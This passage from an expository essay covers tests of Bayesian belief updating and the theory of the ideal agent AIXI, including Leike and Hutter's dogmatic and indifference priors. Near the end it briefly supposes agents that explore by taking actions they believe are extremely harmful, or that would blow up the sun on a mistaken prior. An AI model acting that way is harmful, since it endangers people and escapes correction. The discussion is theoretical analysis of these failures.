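The expectation here uses the agent's own probabilities, but a researcher can only count how often each posterior occurs. These probabilities and frequencies agree only if the agent is right about the signal process. Molavi points out that a group of people can fail a martingale test either because they do not update by Bayes' rule or because they do but are wrong about how their evidence arises.

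Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a draft of a paper published in 2021, turned the martingale property into a test that needs only a record of someone's probabilities over time. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. *Uncertainty* is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is highest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. On average, a Bayesian's movement must equal the reduction in her uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind should therefore be learning a lot, and someone who becomes certain should have changed her probability a good deal beforehand.

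Their simplest example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives a probability to seeing two heads:

| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, then 0.5, then 1 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, then 0.5, then 0 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, then 0, then 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, then 0, then 0 | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, to zero. To see why the two must match, let *a* be her probability before a signal and *b* her probability after it. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (*b* − *a*)² − *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*), which simplifies to (2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*). Since *b* equals *a* on average, the difference averages zero.

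Even a single record of someone's beliefs can be evidence that she is not Bayesian. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has an average movement, the sum of the squared changes in her belief, of 0.25, so her movement can exceed 5 at most 5 per cent of the time. Very low movement in a single record, however, is not evidence against her being Bayesian. If a politician can lose an election only by making a gaffe, and he makes none, an observer's probability that he will win may rise from 0.5 to 1 in tiny daily steps, with total movement close to zero.

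Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteer forecasters gave for 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in their uncertainty could justify. Random noise in their answers would have to be implausibly large to explain this. If a forecaster's beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year, they tended to move too much in the second half as well.

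Two other data sets came closer to passing. The baseball website Fangraphs uses an algorithm to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play, and these estimates moved about 7 per cent too little. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about 5 per cent too much, or about 1 per cent once very small trades were left out. The Fangraphs algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may fail the test because it doesn't take into account how a game reached its current position. Its estimates can still be well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 70 per cent chance win about 70 per cent of the time.

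We would expect excess movement both from people who overreact to news and from Bayesians who overestimate its reliability. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, hears a report that is right 70 per cent of the time, and then learns the truth. If she knows how accurate the report is, her average movement is 0.25, which equals her initial uncertainty. If she thinks the report is right 90 per cent of the time, she moves to 0.9 or 0.1 when she hears it, and it then turns out to be wrong 30 per cent of the time instead of the 10 per cent she expects. Her average movement is 0.41. Her own probabilities implied an average of 0.25, and she updated correctly given her false belief about the report's accuracy.

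The test also has limits. If *a* is 0.5, the difference (2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*) is zero whatever *b* is, so the test can't detect an error in a single update from an even prior. It also requires probabilities. If the observer sees only someone's forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's profits, then for any sequence of forecasts, some Bayesian would be as likely as we please to produce it. For example, a forecast that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times would be extremely unlikely if the only possible outcomes were 0 and 1, but it could easily happen if the person thinks that enormous gains and losses are possible and each swing makes one of them slightly less likely.

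### When the experimenter knows the signals

In a laboratory, the researcher can usually list the signals a participant might see and ask for the participant's probability after each one. This gives a weaker test than one based on the martingale property, but it doesn't require the participant to be right about how often the signals occur.

Suppose a participant gives a probability of 0.5 that an urn contains mostly red balls. The experimenter will draw one ball, either red or blue. She says she would raise her probability to 0.7 after a red ball and to 0.6 after a blue one. No Bayesian could give these answers, because the two posteriors, weighted by the chances she gives to red and blue, must average to 0.5, and both are higher. Answers of 0.4 after red and 0.8 after blue would be consistent with Bayesian updating, since she might hold the absurd belief that red balls are more common in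 a mostly blue urn and be updating on it correctly.

In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (2016), Shmaya and Yariv studied what experiments of this kind can establish. Their condition requires the prior to lie in the *convex hull* of the posteriors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two probabilities of a single event, the hull is the interval between them. The condition in Noor and Yang's *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) is slightly stricter. It requires the prior to be in the hull's relative interior, which for two different probabilities means strictly between them. If the prior equalled one of the two posteriors, the participant would have to think the signal that produces the other is impossible.

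The condition rules out behaviour only if the participant and the experimenter agree on what could have happened. Someone who hears about a red ball may suspect that the experimenter drew several and reported the most interesting one. Shmaya and Yariv show that if an observer can attribute any such suspicion to participants, "anything goes", including patterns that look like overconfidence or a refusal to update. They suggest that experimenters can limit these suspicions by generating the information during the experiment. A participant who watches someone draw the ball can imagine fewer explanations of where it came from.

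### A signal that never comes

Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows what signals a person might have received. Molavi asked what Bayesian updating still rules out in that case, and gave his observer far better data than a real one could have. The observer can read people's beliefs directly from their actions, so he doesn't have to guess at their utilities, as the observer in Zambrano's theorem did. He also sees the beliefs of a very large population of identical people before and after each receives their own signal. He doesn't see the signals or what people believe about them.

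Molavi proves that, when there are finitely many states, almost any such pattern of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. The only requirement is that no posterior gives positive probability to a state that the prior ruled out, which means that each posterior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the prior. With infinitely many states, there must also be a limit to how many times more likely a posterior makes any state than the prior did. The main requirement doesn't apply when a person receives a signal that she was certain would not come, because Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she believes after such a signal.

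Molavi's example has two states, which we can take to be that a new drug works or that it doesn't. Everyone starts with a probability of 0.5 that it works. After hearing a report, a quarter of the people raise their probability to 0.8, and the rest become certain. Nobody becomes less confident, and the average posterior is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.95. It looks as though these people believe whatever they want to be true.

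If encouraging and glowing reports were the only possible kinds, Shmaya and Yariv's condition would exclude this pattern, because both posteriors are above the prior. So the observer adds a third kind, a damning report, and supposes that people began with these probabilities:

| | Encouraging report | Glowing report | Damning report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drug doesn't work | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

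Each row adds up to 0.5, which matches the prior. After an encouraging report, the probability that the drug works is 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. After a glowing report it is 1, because people think that only a drug that works could get one. After a damning report it would be 0. Weighting these probabilities by how likely people think each report is gives 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0, or 0.5, so people don't expect to become more confident.

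In reality, a damning report never comes, perhaps because the company publishes only favourable ones. A quarter of the people hear an encouraging report and three-quarters a glowing one, whether or not the drug works. The reports therefore carry no information, and if half of all such drugs work, half of the people who become certain are wrong. They have the right prior for the drug and use Bayes' rule correctly, so their only mistake is in what they believe about the reports.

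The figure of 0.4375 is one of many solutions. People can't have given an encouraging report a probability above 0.625, because 80 per cent of that probability is part of the 0.5 they give to the drug working. The believed chance of a damning report must therefore be greater than 0.375, but it can be any number between that and 1. (If it is near 1, the damning report would have to be only slightly discouraging.) The observer can infer that people expected some bad news, but not how much.

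The same construction works for other patterns of belief:

1. Take a posterior that people actually reach, and find the state whose probability has grown by the largest factor. At 0.8, this is the state in which the drug works, and the factor is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

2. Suppose that people gave the signal behind this posterior a probability of 1 divided by the factor, here 0.625. No larger probability would fit inside the prior.

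3. Invent an opposite signal with the remaining probability, 0.375, and choose its posterior so that the two average out to the prior. Here that posterior is (0.5 − 0.625 × 0.8)/0.375, which is 0.

4. Do the same for every other posterior, and divide people's expectations among the resulting pairs in any proportions. The posterior of 1 has a factor of 2, so its signal and the opposite signal each have probability 0.5. Giving equal weight to the two pairs produces the table above.

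5. Suppose that in the real world only the first signal of each pair ever occurs, as often as the observer saw its posterior.

To rationalize the clear-sky umbrella rule, the observer could set the prior equal to the average of the posteriors. Molavi's observer already knows the prior, so if the average posterior differs from it, opposite signals have to offset the difference.

### Which errors can be redescribed

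From this, Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian rule for updating produces the same observable beliefs as Bayesian updating with a wrong model of how the evidence arises. This connects the work of economists who assume that people update correctly from false models with that of economists who assume that people use shortcuts or favour evidence that confirms their views. An observer who sees only how people's beliefs about the state change can't tell the two assumptions apart, and they exclude almost no pattern of change.

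This is the general reason an observer can redescribe a bias as a false belief. A person who changes her beliefs too much in response to each piece of news may think her sources are more reliable than they are, and one who barely changes hers may think they are less reliable than they are. The drug enthusiasts may be wishful thinkers, or they may believe they would hear any bad news about the drug. Describing a bias as a false belief often requires assuming that people expect signals nobody has ever mentioned, and we would want evidence of that expectation before accepting the description.

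Better data of the same kind do not help much. Molavi's result holds even if the observer requires people's prior over the states to be correct, so teaching people the true share of drugs that work would not exclude the pattern above. It also holds if the observer sees some of the signals and knows how they arise, as long as people might have others he doesn't know about. For example, a researcher who has read every published report on the drug still can't rule out that somebody talked to a doctor.

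### Should she notice that the signal never comes?

Molavi's proofs cover one change of belief, from a prior to a posterior. He says that they extend trivially to longer records but does not write out the extension. It should hold for a record of finite length, because the observer can repeat the construction at each step, pairing every change of belief with an opposite signal that might have come instead.

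Over a long record, though, it becomes harder to keep believing that damning reports are possible when none arrive. Suppose a woman treats a new drug each month as in the example. She expects a damning report 43.75 per cent of the time, so she gives ten months without one a probability of 0.5625 to the tenth power, or about 0.003. If she began with even a 1 per cent suspicion that damning reports never come, their absence alone would raise it to about 76 per cent after ten months and 99.9 per cent after twenty. If she also suspected that good reports come whether or not a drug works, she would stop treating them as evidence that it does.

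An observer who wants to keep calling her a Bayesian must say that she had no such suspicion. If she was certain of her table from the start, she will treat twenty months of good news as an amazing coincidence and learn nothing from it. Such agents are now common in economics. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) work out how people behave in the long run when they apply Bayes' rule to a set of models that may not include the true one. The rule shifts probability among those models but never adds a new one.

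Most of us would expect a sensible person to become suspicious eventually. As Noor and Yang describe it, a 2012 model by Pietro Ortoleva has an agent who follows Bayes' rule after events she anticipated but reconsiders her prior after one she thought sufficiently unlikely. She would notice the missing reports, but she would depart from ordinary Bayesian updating by changing her prior. A perfect Bayesian may therefore never notice, and can do so only if she had allowed in advance for the possibility that reports could go missing.

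Seeing how the drugs turn out would be a more direct test. A glowing report makes the woman certain that a drug works, but half of these drugs fail. When she accepts that one has failed, she comes to believe something she had given probability zero. This is the only kind of change that Molavi's condition forbids. The observer could reply that the failure was a signal she thought impossible, but then Bayes' rule no longer explains her new belief. If the glowing report had raised her probability only to 0.99, she could have accepted each failure without breaking the rule, but the observer would have to attribute so many failures to very bad luck.

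### Restrictions with force

Molavi describes two assumptions that would each let Bayesian updating rule out some behaviour. One is that people have correct beliefs about the signal process. Their posteriors must then average to the prior in fact, as well as in their own expectations. In the drug example, the average posterior is 0.95 and the prior is 0.5, so the assumption fails. Benoît and Dubra's bound relies on this assumption, and so does Augenblick and Rabin's test when they take excess movement in beliefs as evidence against rational forecasters. Molavi thinks the assumption is most plausible in laboratories, where the experimenter controls the signals and can tell participants how they are generated.

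However, participants may not believe what experimenters tell them. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the signal process the experimenter had described. If that is typical, even a laboratory result that violates the martingale property may reflect doubt about the experiment rather than an error in updating.

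The other assumption is that the observer can ask for people's beliefs about everything in their model of the world, including the signals. People can still be wrong about the evidence, but the observer knows how they are wrong. Suppose the woman tells him the whole table of probabilities for drugs and reports before any report arrives. After an encouraging report she must move to exactly 0.8, and a false belief about the reports cannot explain a move to 0.9. In general, each signal rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the remaining ones must keep their old proportions.

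The restriction is even tighter if her model includes only whether the drug works. The only thing she can then learn is the answer, so her probability must stay at 0.5 or move to 0 or 1. A posterior of 0.8 means either that she is not a Bayesian or that her model includes something the observer did not ask about. He can conclude that she is not a Bayesian only if he can also limit what she might have heard.

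Asking about the signals would also distinguish the two women who read their barometers backwards, because only the one with a false belief would say beforehand that the barometer falls before dry weather. Noor and Yang mention a less demanding version by Bohren and Hauser, who ask people to forecast their own posteriors and work out when the forecasts and the posteriors they later hold fit a single Bayesian model, even a false one.

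### Limiting the false beliefs by a reason for them

Noor and Yang argue that analysts should not be entirely free to explain away violations of a theory, so anyone who attributes a false model of the evidence to a person should also give a plausible reason why the person would hold it. The reason they propose is distrust: a person told that a signal comes from a certain process assigns some probability to this and the rest to another source, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

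Distrust of a signal's stated accuracy can produce familiar biases. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Suppose someone is told a signal's accuracy but thinks it equally likely that the true accuracy is 70 per cent. If she starts from a belief of 50 per cent, a signal that is really 55 per cent accurate moves her to 62.5 per cent, which is too far, and one that is really 90 per cent accurate moves her to 80 per cent, which is not far enough.

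Distrust, unlike an unrestricted false belief, can be tested against several well-known biases. Under Bayes' rule, only the ratio of a signal's probabilities in the different states affects the update, so the posterior should stay the same if the signal becomes a thousand times rarer in every state. Noor and Yang show that some non-Bayesian updating rules also have this property, but that a distrustful Bayesian's updating need not, because a rare message makes her question its source.

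They illustrate this with text messages asking for money. A relative asks with probability 2/3 if she needs money and 1/3 if she doesn't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001, which have the same ratio. A scammer posing as either of them always asks. Suppose the recipient starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person is in need. If she trusts both messages completely, she should raise it to 0.667 in both cases. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a scam, she raises it to 0.663 for the relative, but only to 0.502 for the acquaintance.

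## Universal priors that make AIXI follow any policy, from 2015

In Molavi's drug example, the longer a woman goes without seeing a damning report, the more reason she has to suspect that such reports never come. An agent that chooses its own actions may not get even this evidence, because it never sees what would have followed from the actions it didn't take. Computer scientists have studied the problem using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every world a computer could simulate. In 2015 Hutter and his student Jan Leike proved that experience doesn't always correct a bias in these weights, and that a suitable choice of them makes AIXI follow almost any policy.

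### An agent that considers every computable world

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate (strictly, approximate from below). It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, according to a fixed *discounting* schedule, and in some versions rewards after a finite lifetime count for nothing.

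A *universal prior* is any prior that gives positive weight to all of these environments. The usual one, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, favours simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about one in a million. The length of the shortest program is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*. It depends on the programming language, which the theory represents as a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run the programs of any other. An environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another, so each machine gives a different universal prior.

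An observer who explains AIXI's behaviour can't choose its utility function, which is the discounted sum of its rewards. The observer sees the whole policy and can choose only the weights the prior gives to environments, which must all be positive. In this theory, an environment includes the state of the world, how evidence arises, and which actions bring reward. If AIXI carries an umbrella frame with no cloth, the observer can say that it expects a reward for doing so, though not that it enjoys it. The observer can therefore use beliefs to rationalize behaviour, where Zambrano's theorem used invented utilities.

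Someone had pointed this out earlier in an online discussion of the complete class theorem. For any rule for choosing actions, we can imagine a world that ends after *N* steps with probability 2⁻ᴺ. When it ends, the agent gets an extra reward if its last action followed the rule. Any step may be the last, so the agent does best to follow the rule at every step. A prior that gives this world probability 1 rationalizes the rule, but it isn't universal, because it gives every other world zero weight.

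### Why the reference machine matters little for prediction

Suppose an agent only has to predict a sequence of symbols and can't influence it. Any program for one reference machine also runs on another if we put an interpreter in front of it. A 200-bit interpreter makes every program at most 200 bits longer, so the second machine's prior gives any sequence at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ times the probability that the first machine's prior gives it. Measured in bits, as in Ryabko's results, the total loss from using the second prior is at most 200 bits greater however long the sequence is, which comes to at most 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

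For this reason, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant, and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. A predictor can still make many errors at first. On a machine whose shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits, nothing guarantees fewer than 1,000 errors. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a poor enough machine can make the bound on errors as large as we like. But the bound is always finite, and a predictor recovers from early errors because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

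Some people hoped that the same would hold for action. Hutter had proved that no policy dominates AIXI's, and in his 2005 book he wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". But an agent learns only about the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth while it follows that policy, but its estimates for other policies may not, just as someone who always orders the same dish at a restaurant learns how good that dish is but nothing about the rest of the menu.

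### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) formalized this gap as a theorem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.3, and the right lever always gives 0.9. Let π be the policy of always pulling the left lever. We want a universal prior under which AIXI follows π.

1. Start with any universal prior, and average the predictions of all the environments using its weights. Call this average the ordinary mixture.

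2. Build a new environment that copies the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the environment pays zero from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.

3. Choose a small number ε, here 0.1. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1, and if we rescale these two they become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 and 0.09. Every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, so the new prior is still universal.

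4. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their weights in the ratio of 10 to 1 after one pull and after a million.

5. Compare the agent's options at any point. If it continues with π, both parts of the prior predict the same rewards, worth 0.3 on average. If it departs, the punishing environment pays nothing and the ordinary mixture pays at most 1, so departing is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

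In general, continuing to follow π is worth more than ε, and departing from it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. In the lever example, even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to the right lever giving a reward of 0.9, the agent would value pulling it at only 0.08.

Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. Any reward from pulling the right lever would refute the punishing environment, which gives such a reward zero probability, but the agent never pulls that lever. Its false belief correctly predicts everything it observes, so unlike the woman who waits for a damning report, it has no missing evidence to explain.

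The theorem requires the policy to be *computable*, meaning that a program could carry it out. The agent is also sure to follow the policy only while its expected value under the ordinary mixture is above ε. If the left lever stopped giving rewards, that value would eventually fall below 0.1, and the agent might then try the other lever because it would risk little by doing so. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an AIXI that only ever outputs "I am stupid". They suggest that if ε is small enough, nobody may be able to punish the agent consistently enough to stop it, since an occasional accidental reward could keep the expected value above ε.

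Discounting makes the second condition less important than it seems. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. With finitely many possible actions and observations, there are finitely many histories of 44 steps. The policy has a positive expected value after each of them, so we can choose an ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies the policy for 44 steps, and its total reward is within 0.01 of the policy's in any environment.

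If AIXI has a finite lifetime, the policy doesn't have to be computable, because a program can store everything the policy does within that lifetime in a finite table. So for any deterministic policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life.

### When every action is equally good, or no action is proved good

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and lives for *m* steps. On the new reference machine, each program begins with a key of *m* random bits. If the key has a 1 at some step, the machine switches the agent's action to the other one before passing it to the environment.

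With a lifetime of two steps, the possible keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally likely. If the agent chooses 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, each with probability 1/4. If it chooses 1 both times, the environment receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, again each with probability 1/4. The agent expects the same thing whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to prefer one choice to another.

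An agent with the indifference prior cares about reward but believes it can't affect how much it gets. A small payment for one action would reveal that Zambrano's umbrella carrier is indifferent, but an agent with either of these priors might not respond to such an offer. Under the indifference prior, it would expect to be paid equally often whatever it did. An agent with the dogmatic prior would expect no reward for departing from its policy, even if promised a payment.

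Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a third example, the *Gödel prior*. No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, so Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which searches through programs of limited length and running time. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected reward. AIXItl uses a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its expected reward, and at each step it takes the action from the proven program with the highest estimate.

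Leike describes a reference machine that works like an ordinary one but also spends some time at each step searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it finds one, it reports an expected reward of 2, although no expected reward can exceed 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always give the same output. But a proof that some program never overstates its reward would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore never finds a program that it can prove never overstates its reward, however high its limits are.

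The two machines give every environment the same probabilities, so this isn't a case of a false belief. An observer who knew all of AIXItl's probabilities still couldn't predict what it does without knowing how it represents them.

### Optimality and intelligence depend on the prior

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* in the class of computable environments, meaning that no other policy dominates it. If policies A and B differ, they choose different actions after some history. We can then write a short program for an environment that plays out that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what A would do and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B there, so B doesn't dominate A. This environment is computable even if A is not, because the program needs to contain only one of A's choices.

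Even a policy of carrying an umbrella frame with no cloth is undominated, because one of these environments gives it a reward of 1 forever. Hutter's earlier theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds, but an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

The same problem affects a definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, is a policy's expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest if the weights come from its own prior, since that is the average it maximizes.

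If the measure and the agent use different universal priors, AIXI can score as close to the minimum as we like. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior will follow it. We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure's prior. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull the left lever. We give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where pulling left first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and spread the remaining 0.01 over all other environments. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that pulls the right lever first scores at least 0.99. By a similar argument, doing nothing scores very close to the maximum under some universal prior.

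Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the universal prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary, but it also states AIXI's optimality relative to that prior. There may be good reasons to give simple environments more weight, but they do not determine which machine we should use to measure simplicity.

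### Restricting the prior

Requiring positive weight on every state ruled out the suede shoes, but it does not rule out the dogmatic prior. That prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, including those where departing from the policy is safe and brings more reward.

A stricter requirement is that the machine behind the prior should be simple. We could agree on an ordinary machine and limit how many bits it needs to simulate the new one. We could also limit how many bits the new machine needs to simulate the ordinary one, so that no ordinary environment becomes too complex. Leike gives upper limits on both costs for his constructions, leaving aside a constant that depends on the ordinary machine:

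| Prior | Bits needed to run the new machine on the ordinary one | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | Length of the shortest description of π, plus that of ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Indifference | Length of the shortest description of the lifetime *m* | *m* |
| Gödel | Length of the shortest description of Peano arithmetic | 0 |

Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 4 extra bits when ε is 0.1, and only 20 when ε is one in a million. Most of the bits needed to specify a dogma go to describing the policy. "Always pull the left lever" and "carry the umbrella only when the sky is clear" have very short descriptions, so a limit on length would have to be extremely tight to exclude them.

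Such limits do exclude some explanations. Suppose we allow only machines with descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these, and each one's prior can make at most one policy uniquely optimal. An agent that makes 2,000 choices between two actions can make them in 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways, so almost none of these sequences are uniquely optimal under any allowed prior. An observer could still explain them all with the indifference prior, because the number 2,000 has a short description. To exclude that prior, we also have to limit the number of bits needed in the other direction, which is 2,000 here.

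With both limits in place, an observer can no longer use either of these constructions to rationalize a long, patternless record, but can still rationalize simple, foolish behaviour. The limits also depend on which machine we agreed to treat as ordinary. If that machine already has a short program for the punishing environment, the dogma adds almost no complexity. Simplicity is also a weak guide for choosing between explanations of a person's behaviour.

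Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence on a starting machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with the chance of each move depending on how short a program the first machine needs to simulate the second. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down in the long run, those shares, called a *stationary distribution*, would give every machine a natural weight. Müller found in 2010 that no such distribution exists, and Leike and Hutter call his attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

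Participants in the LessWrong discussion thought that an ordinary programming language such as C++ would probably avoid the problem, since someone would have to design a language specially to make hell likely. This seems plausible for the constructions above, but the participants acknowledged that they had no proof. One of them added that, whatever the language, an opponent who could choose the environment could still make AIXI do very badly.

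### Short horizons and worlds without traps

Some agents escape the dogmatic prior because they care only about the next reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next bit in a sequence, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent with a long horizon sticks to this policy because it is worth about 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at such tasks if it cares only about the next reward, because it is then so "hedonistic" that no threat of hell can deter it.

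The theorem's conditions explain why. Once the agent has learned the pattern, it knows on some steps that the policy is about to make a wrong prediction. The policy's expected reward on such a step is close to zero, so the agent loses almost nothing by departing from it. When the agent departs and receives a reward, it can rule out the punishing environment. The same short horizon does not help with the levers, because the left lever is worth 0.3 on every pull and the threatened punishment begins at once. An agent that cares only about the next reward also can't plan to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later.

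Another exception involves ergodic Markov decision processes. In a *Markov decision process*, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If the process is *ergodic*, the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, if its prior covers only finite processes of this kind and it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

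Both conditions are necessary for the argument. Exploring the whole process takes a fixed number of steps, which become an ever smaller part of the future as the agent's horizon grows. If the horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent. For example, an agent that always discounts by 0.9 per step never looks much more than 44 steps ahead. The condition on environments requires the prior to give zero weight to any world with a permanent punishment. This is a serious drawback, because some real-world mistakes can't be undone, and an agent with this prior would see no danger in them.

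### Making the agent explore

Choosing a better universal prior does not fully solve the problem of exploration. Laurent Orseau proved that with any universal prior, AIXI eventually fails to act optimally in some computable environment. He calls this the *good enough effect*. The agent decides that its current policy is good enough and that exploring further would lose more reward than it would gain, so it never discovers a better option that becomes available later.

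Other agents keep exploring regardless of their prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp acts like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a certain amount by exploring, then explores for the length of its horizon. The average difference between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero in every computable environment, provided its horizon grows more slowly than its age. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

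*Thompson sampling* explores less deliberately. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, it draws the punishing environment ten times out of eleven. Otherwise it draws one from the ordinary mixture and may pull the right lever. One reward is then enough to end its belief in the punishing environment. Leike proved that the expected gap between this policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.

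Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while it learns. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayesian agent that thinks the 100 unknown levers are equally likely to be the good one stays with the first lever and loses a total of 1 compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the good one, and loses about 50.

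Neither remedy is safe in a world with traps. If one of two doors leads to endless reward and the other to none, and the agent can't tell which is which, any choice may be disastrous. An agent that must eventually do as well as possible in every environment has to try every trap, in case it leads to reward. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on. Leike describes the dilemma as a choice between getting caught in a trap and not being optimal in this sense, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord.

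Adding exploration also changes what we assume about how the agent chooses actions. BayesExp and Thompson sampling don't always take the action with the highest expected reward, so they are not Bayes-optimal agents with better priors. An observer who knows that an agent explores in one of these ways can rule out its pulling the left lever forever while the right one gives more reward, without placing any restriction on its prior.

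Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about which of the two to change. One proposed a learning phase in which an operator forces the agent to try different actions, so that it learns that departing from its policy does not lead to hell. Another replied that the agent might also give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, a belief that no safe period of training could refute.

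The same participant argued that no minimum rate of exploration could be right for every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how likely the first theory is. This seems a good argument that exploration cannot replace a reasonable prior, although it doesn't provide a way to find one.

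### Recent work on choosing a universal prior

Researchers still use universal priors, and how to choose one remains an open problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. They fix one reference machine for most of their theory, and acknowledge that a bad universal prior, such as the dogmatic one, can stop AIXI from converging to optimal action.

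The theory in *Realism about the external world* avoids choosing a machine by counting as its predictions only those that hold for every machine. This works for prediction, but it would leave an agent with a finite lifetime almost no conclusions about how to act, because whenever the agent has two possible actions, some universal priors disagree about which is better.

Another idea is to average over all the machines, which Young does for prediction with a second prior, or *hyperprior*, that gives each universal machine a weight. As the agent sees more data, machines that predicted it badly lose weight. But Young proves that unless we restrict the weights in the hyperprior, the possible averages are exactly the priors we can get by choosing a single machine. This is because an average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average, and we can also split any universal prior into a mixture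 of others. More data wouldn't necessarily help an agent with a dogmatic prior either, since its observations contain no information about what happens when it departs from its policy.

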